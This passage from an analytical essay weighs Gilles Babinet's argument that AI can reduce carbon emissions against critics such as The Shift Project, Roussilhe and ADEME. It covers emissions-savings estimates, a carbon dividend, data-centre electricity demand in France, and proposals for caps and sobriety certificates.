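Other estimates are higher. Semafor's *AI has potential to cut carbon emissions, IEA says* (2025) describes a study in which the savings reach billions of tonnes a year. In a report that Google commissioned in 2023, Boston Consulting Group put them at 5% to 10% of world emissions by 2030. *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle* (Tatot and Vermot Desroches, 2024) quotes that range for the whole world, but also for a single organisation, citing a 2022 article by the firm's chief executive. Someone seems to have applied an estimate for one company to the whole world.

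### What the critics find wrong with such estimates

Roussilhe traced an older claim of the same kind, that each tonne of CO2 emitted by digital technology avoids ten tonnes elsewhere. Stéphane Richard, then head of the telecoms company Orange, repeated it on French radio in December 2020. Roussilhe puts the sector's worldwide footprint at about 1.5 billion tonnes in 2020, so the ratio would imply that it avoided 15 billion tonnes elsewhere, more than China emits. Babinet doesn't use the ratio in his essays, but it was circulating in his industry when he wrote them.

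The claim generally goes back to reports by two industry bodies, GeSI and the mobile operators' association GSMA. GSMA estimated that mobile technology avoided 2.14 billion tonnes of emissions. Home-sharing was the largest single item, at about 10%. GSMA's analysts asked 6,100 people in seven countries whether they used home-sharing apps and for how many nights. They assumed that each night caused 61% less CO2 than a hotel night in the United States and 89% less in Europe, using figures from a study commissioned by Airbnb. They calculated a saving of 56.2 kilograms per smartphone user and multiplied it by 3.94 billion users to reach about 221 million tonnes.

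The result depends on what people would have done without the app. If someone who would otherwise have stayed home flies to Lisbon for the weekend because they found a cheap room, the app has added a flight instead of replacing a hotel night. Roussilhe calculates that at least 888 million tonnes of the total, about 40%, depend on that one survey.

GeSI's 2015 report relied on even bolder assumptions. It estimated that smart farming could save 2 billion tonnes of emissions by assuming that farms would cut their energy use, fertiliser use and emissions from animal digestion by 65% each. Babinet's argument about farms doesn't establish the size of the cuts either, but he is more cautious than GeSI because he doesn't assume a figure.

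The IEA's estimate is better than these because the agency starts from particular industrial processes and states what would have to happen first. But it is still a scenario, and Roussilhe quotes a 2023 review in which Bieser and colleagues concluded that existing studies give no reliable basis for estimating the reductions actually achieved. Roussilhe himself thinks that digital technology has not noticeably changed the world's emissions trend, and that its effects are easier to assess within a single organisation.

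Tatot and Vermot Desroches reached a similar conclusion for the CESE, an assembly of employers, unions and associations that advises the French government and parliament. They found it very hard to estimate AI's environmental harms and benefits, even to an order of magnitude. They added that most AI serves finance, targeted marketing and now industry, and that oil companies use it to extract more oil.

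They were not hostile to Babinet's idea, and they list dozens of uses that fit it. Rotterdam put sensors in more than 6,000 bins so that its lorries could skip the empty ones. The city aimed to replace 203 fixed rounds with 165 flexible ones and drive 20% fewer kilometres. Anyone can check the distance saved by comparing the lorries' mileage before and after, whereas Babinet offers much less that readers can check about navigation.

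In a teaching module for the AI Cafés that Babinet promotes, Café IA (2025) also warns that people often present AI as a solution to environmental problems while playing down its harms and the rebound effect.

### Small models and generative AI

The bins in Rotterdam do not need generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and video. Tatot and Vermot Desroches observe that most AI in use, for instance in fraud detection and maintenance, runs on simple models that need about as much computing as other digital services. Generative AI needs far more and accounts for much of the new demand for electricity.

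In *Le coût environnemental de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Danièle Obono, a left-wing member of the National Assembly, reports ADEME's view that traditional AI brings real gains in precise, limited settings such as industrial optimisation and weather forecasting. As of 2026, the agency knew of no environmentally beneficial use of consumer generative AI, which attracts nearly all the investment, though someone may yet document one. The usual comparison therefore sets gains that come largely from traditional AI against environmental harm that comes largely from generative AI.

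The distinction supports Babinet's case for small models, such as one that controls the heating in a school. Its footprint is negligible and shouldn't fairly include the electricity that people use to generate videos, so its net saving depends almost entirely on rebound. But the distinction also weakens his broader case for AI, because the makers of video generators cannot claim credit for the school's lower gas bill. The school would save just as much if nobody had built a chatbot, and a government can support AI heating controls without also accommodating chatbots.

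Babinet doesn't make this distinction in his essays, which he wrote well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Green IA* came out sixteen months later, and the publisher's summary treats AI as a single technology. The notes to a podcast about the book, Audible's *Défis et opportunités de l'IA dans la transition écologique avec Gilles Babinet*, mention the decarbonisation of industrial processes and his own use of ChatGPT to work through complex documents, without separating the two.

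## What does he propose, and what do his critics want instead?

Babinet would put a price on carbon, return the money to households and let companies and consumers decide which uses are still worth paying for. His essays contain no plan for the state to sort good uses of AI from bad ones. His critics expect France to run short of clean electricity, and they want limits on how much of it digital technology may use.

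### The carbon dividend

In the machine-learning essay, Babinet endorses a carbon dividend, a carbon tax whose whole revenue goes back to households. The tax would start at €50 a tonne, cover all economic activity in the EU and apply to imports. He puts French emissions at about 7 tonnes of CO2 per person, so the tax would raise about €350 per person. If everyone receives an equal share, someone who emits 4 tonnes pays €200 through higher prices, gets €350 back and gains €150. Someone who emits 12 tonnes pays €600 and loses €250. Both save €50 for every tonne they cut, because the dividend doesn't depend on what they emit.

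The plan comes from the Institut Montaigne's economic adviser, Éric Chaney. His *Dividende carbone* (2020) puts emissions at 7.1 tonnes of CO2 per French person for 2017. This figure includes the CO2 that foreign factories emit to make France's imports and excludes what French factories emit to make exports. Babinet's figure of 7 tonnes is therefore consistent with a tax that covers imports.

However, the figure covers only CO2. ADEME's estimates imply about 10 tonnes a person once other greenhouse gases are included. Those gases make up much of farming's emissions, so a tax on CO2 alone would do little about the sector Babinet uses as his main example. Chaney says governments could extend the scheme to the other gases, starting with methane.

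Paying the money back is partly a response to the yellow-vest protests of 2018, which made the French government drop an increase in its carbon tax on fuel, already €45 a tonne. Babinet's starting price is barely higher, but it would apply to far more of the economy. He also expects the tax to help European companies, because the EU emits 0.18 kilograms of CO2 per dollar of output, against 0.32 in the United States and 0.59 in China. Countries that want to sell to Europe would have a reason to cut their industrial emissions. Chaney would exempt those that charge the same carbon price at home.

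### What the tax would do to a data centre

By Babinet's figures, a data centre that uses 1 terawatt-hour a year causes 65,000 tonnes of CO2 on French electricity and 417,000 tonnes on American electricity. At €50 a tonne, the tax comes to €3.25 million in France and €20.9 million in the United States. If the operator pays €70 per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs €70 million a year. The table also includes a price of €250 a tonne, which a French government commission recommended in 2019 for 2030.

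| Carbon price | At 65 g per kWh (France) | At 417 g per kWh (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| €50 a tonne | €3.25 million, 5% of the electricity bill | €20.9 million, 30% |
| €250 a tonne | €16.3 million, 23% | €104 million, 149% |

At the starting price, an operator in France would hardly notice the tax, especially since AI companies also spend heavily on chips. Chaney argues that prices do change behaviour, citing the oil shocks. The price of oil rose fivefold between 1972 and 1979, and American emissions per person fell by 13% between 1970 and 1983. The tax would add 5% to an electricity bill, which is a much weaker incentive.

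The difference between the two grids matters more, because an operator who could choose between them would save €17.6 million a year by choosing the cleaner one. The tax would therefore move data centres to cleaner grids more than it would restrain their growth. This would reduce emissions, but it would also bring more data centres to France, which is what The Shift Project fears.

Babinet doesn't mention that power stations in the EU already have to buy a permit for each tonne of carbon they emit. Chaney would exempt them from the new tax so that nobody pays twice. Permits cost about €26 when Chaney wrote, and he wanted to raise the price to at least 80% of the tax rate. It passed €50 in 2021 without any new tax, and the consumption of European data centres has kept growing.

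The border charge is the part that would be new for digital technology, and it would be the hardest to apply. If a French office uses a chatbot that runs in Virginia, it is importing a service made with American electricity. Chaney would tax imported services too, but he admits that their carbon content is hard to establish. Officials would need to know which data centre handled a request and how much electricity it used, and AI companies rarely publish that information.

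### Equipment, data and skills

The tax would hardly affect how often people replace their phones and laptops. For a device that causes 80 kilograms of CO2 in manufacture and 5 kilograms a year in use, the tax on manufacture is only €4. Yet keeping that device for six years instead of four cuts its average emissions from 25 kilograms a year (80 ÷ 4 + 5) to about 18 (80 ÷ 6 + 5).

In this example, greater efficiency can't make up for early replacement. Even if each new model used no electricity, replacing it every four years would cause 20 kilograms of emissions a year, more than keeping the current model for six years. But on a grid as carbon-intensive as the American one, use would cause 32 kilograms a year, and a new model that used about a fifth less electricity would justify the shorter cycle. For a French household, the advice is to keep the device. Slower replacement, which Babinet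 supports in the March 2021 essay, would therefore do more than his carbon price to reduce emissions from making phones and laptops. But he doesn't say what a government should do about the leasing deals and phone subsidies he blames for early replacement.

Babinet wants data shared more widely because he believes people cause much environmental damage through lack of information. In the machine-learning essay, he takes air transport as the model, since airlines have shared standardised data on aircraft, flights and bookings worldwide for more than twenty years. In farming, by contrast, intermediaries profit from keeping data opaque. In cities, American platforms hold most of the data on how people travel. Babinet thinks this data may be of general interest and wants others to have access to it. For instance, a city that knew where people order cars at night could run a bus there.

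He doesn't resolve the difficulties of making companies share data. Travel records can reveal where a person lives and works, and a company that has to hand over its data may collect less of it. He also doesn't say who would decide what counts as general interest, or whether the companies would be paid. His call for common standards in industry and supply chains is easier to put into practice. Two hauliers can't automatically combine partial loads if their systems describe the loads differently, so both gain from a common standard.

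He also wants universities to teach climate scientists to code and data scientists to understand politics, and to create research chairs for models with many variables. His own course at HEC Paris is a small example. Training won't reduce emissions by itself, but the IEA also cites a lack of digital skills as one reason energy companies are slow to adopt AI.

In a March 2024 report, the national AI committee on which he sat recommended that France become a pioneer of "AI for the planet", with more environmental transparency, more research on low-impact models and more use of AI in the energy transition. It also called for France to become a major centre of computing power. These were the committee's collective positions and don't show what Babinet himself argued for. Transparency has improved little since then, as most AI models still come with no environmental information.

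### The Shift Project's case for limits

The Shift Project observes that efficiency has not stopped digital emissions from growing. Its *AI, data, and computing* (2025) puts the growth at 6% a year worldwide and compares it with the 45% cut between 2020 and 2030 that the industry's own associations have accepted as a target. Ten years of growth at 6% would raise emissions by about 80%.

The group attributes the growth to a loop in which companies build data centres because they expect people to use AI, then look for new uses for the computing power. Free chatbots and image generators then attract users who never asked for them. More efficient chips speed up the loop by making each use cheaper. The Shift Project therefore argues that efficiency can reduce consumption only if people also use fewer devices, less data and less computing.

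Jancovici and Ferreboeuf (2025), in *AI: We need ecological planning for digital technology*, want governments to plan digital technology as they plan other sectors with climate targets. They call for clear caps on its electricity use over 5, 10 and 25 years. A public debate would decide which uses are desirable, on ethical as well as environmental grounds. They also want Europe to develop specialised AI systems for particular industries, since companies that examine their needs often find general-purpose generative AI less relevant than they had expected. Babinet could accept much of this, since his best examples are specialised tools.

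In the report's summary, The Shift Project calculates that data centres worldwide could use no more than 1,000 terawatt-hours a year if they are to cut their emissions by 90%, even if electricity and manufacturing became as clean as the most ambitious plans allow. Under the IEA's forecast, they will almost reach that limit by 2030.

Organisations would have to apply the same discipline to each AI tool. They would set an energy and carbon budget, work out what the tool has to do, estimate its consumption, and simplify it or restrict who uses it. If it still exceeded the budget, they would replace it with a lighter tool, possibly one without AI. The group tests the method on an assistant that summarises meetings.

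### Who gets France's electricity?

France generated more than 95% of its electricity from nuclear and renewable sources in 2025 and exports a surplus, which makes it attractive for data centres. The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), a note of 26 November, calls relying on that surplus a very risky bet, because cars, heating and factories also have to switch to electricity and the surplus could disappear by 2035. Using it for data centres today would also reduce exports that replace power from coal and gas in neighbouring countries.

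On the note's high trajectory, data centres would use 80 terawatt-hours in 2035, twice as much as all French transport would need by then. In 2050 they would use 120, more than all of industry. According to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), project developers had reserved 5 gigawatts of grid capacity at the end of 2024 and nearly 21 in October 2026. French companies hold only 9% of the reserved capacity.

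The high trajectory assumes that developers will build a large share of the projects that already have a right to connect, which may not happen. The grid operator RTE and ADEME's consultants both expect less than half of those 80 terawatt-hours in 2035. The Shift Project itself says that conflicts over electricity should remain limited until 2035 unless renewables grow more slowly than planned. But LeMagIT reports that the projects' grid reservations already compete with plans to decarbonise industry, and that a steelworks may have to wait for a connection while the data centre ahead of it is still only planned.

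The strongest objection to relying on Babinet's tax is the argument about scarcity. A data centre that uses 1 terawatt-hour of French electricity causes 0.065 million tonnes of CO2. Electric cars that need 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres could drive 5 billion kilometres on the same electricity, and petrol cars emitting 150 grams per kilometre would emit 0.75 million tonnes over that distance. Giving the electricity to the data centre therefore adds about ten times as much CO2 as the data centre's own emissions suggest, but only if there isn't enough electricity for both.

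The tax also applies to petrol. It would cost the drivers €37.5 million over those 5 billion kilometres, which would make them willing to pay more for electricity. This works if power goes to whoever values it most, but it doesn't help the steelworks, which is waiting for a connection that someone else has reserved.

President Macron wants France to produce more electricity. Boursorama's *EPR : Macron va annoncer "dans quelques jours" huit nouveaux réacteurs* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 he said he would soon announce eight large reactors on top of the six announced in 2022, and presented nuclear power as an advantage for France in the AI race. Lausson (2026) notes in *La France aura besoin de plus d'électricité, Macron promet 8 réacteurs nucléaires* that Macron had not yet given a cost, sites or a timetable.

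Jancovici, a well-known supporter of nuclear power, objected four days later. In RTL's *Il n'y a pas de place pour développer l'IA* (2026), he argues that the electricity from new reactors should not go to data centres, because other essential sectors need it. The figures support him if data centres follow the high trajectory. Eight reactors of 1.67 gigawatts each, running 80% of the time, would produce about 94 terawatt-hours a year, less than the 120 that data centres would use in 2050. If the centres stayed near RTE's forecast, the same reactors would leave plenty of electricity for other sectors. Either way, the reactors would come too late for 2035, since EDF doesn't expect even the first of the earlier six before 2038.

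### Choosing technologies

Philippe Bihouix, an engineer who writes about natural resources, wants society to choose collectively which technologies deserve limited energy, materials and money. He calls this "techno-discernement" in *Nous devons faire le tri dans nos rêves d’enfants gâtés*, published in We Demain in August 2026, and would apply it to giant scientific instruments as well as data centres. He objects to AI partly because companies build data centres faster than anyone can build clean power supplies for them.

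Bihouix's approach addresses problems that a carbon tax misses, since copper and tantalum remain scarce and destructive to mine even when the mine runs on clean electricity. But a collective choice needs a procedure, and people would disagree about which uses are self-indulgent. A parliament that had rationed computing in 2015 might well have cut research on the models that now improve weather forecasts. A carbon tax has the advantage that nobody needs to foresee which uses will prove valuable.

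### Sobriety certificates

Nicolaï and Peragin (2022), in *Les certificats de sobriété numérique comme instrument de régulation de la pollution*, propose a policy between pricing and planning. The state would require digital companies to achieve a certain amount of digital sobriety but let them choose how. They could improve their own operations or help their customers consume less. For example, a streaming service might lower its default picture quality, and a telecoms company might get its customers to keep their phones longer. Each approved action would earn certificates towards the company's obligation.

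The model is the energy-saving certificate, which has obliged French energy suppliers to help their customers save energy since 2006. Suppliers in France, Britain and Italy exceeded their targets, but they pursued the easiest savings first. The authorities mostly credited standard actions with savings calculated in advance, so nobody knows exactly how much energy was saved. Suppliers also passed the costs on to all their customers, including those who got no help.

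Nicolaï and Peragin leave open whether companies should be able to trade the certificates. Trading would let companies with cheap options do more and sell the surplus to others. But a few giants could control the market, and they note that four companies accounted for half of French internet traffic in 2018. It is also hard to choose a unit. Certificates could count CO2, kilowatt-hours or bytes, and Nicolaï and Peragin would place the obligation on companies that contribute to data traffic. That made more sense before ChatGPT, because a chatbot's written answer contains very few bytes but can take a lot of computing. A scheme based on traffic would therefore put a heavy burden on video and little on AI.

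### Price against volume

Babinet and his critics agree on more than the quarrel over 5G suggested. He wants people to keep equipment longer and, according to the publisher's summary of *Green IA*, accepts that they must consume less. The Shift Project says digital tools can help the transition. They disagree about who should set the limit. Babinet wants to restrain environmental damage by putting a cost on it, "while at the same time continuing to stimulate innovation". Chaney goes further and says that a single, sufficiently high carbon price makes regulating particular industries unnecessary.

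The Shift Project sees that as the mistake. A tax fixes the price but leaves the volume uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. A government could combine them by capping the electricity available to data centres and auctioning it, so that officials wouldn't have to judge the merits of each chatbot. Under Babinet's tax, a data centre that can outbid a steelworks for electricity gets it, regardless of what either does for the climate. Under The Shift Project's plan, the data centre would have to wait until there was room below the cap. Babinet has not publicly responded to the proposed caps.
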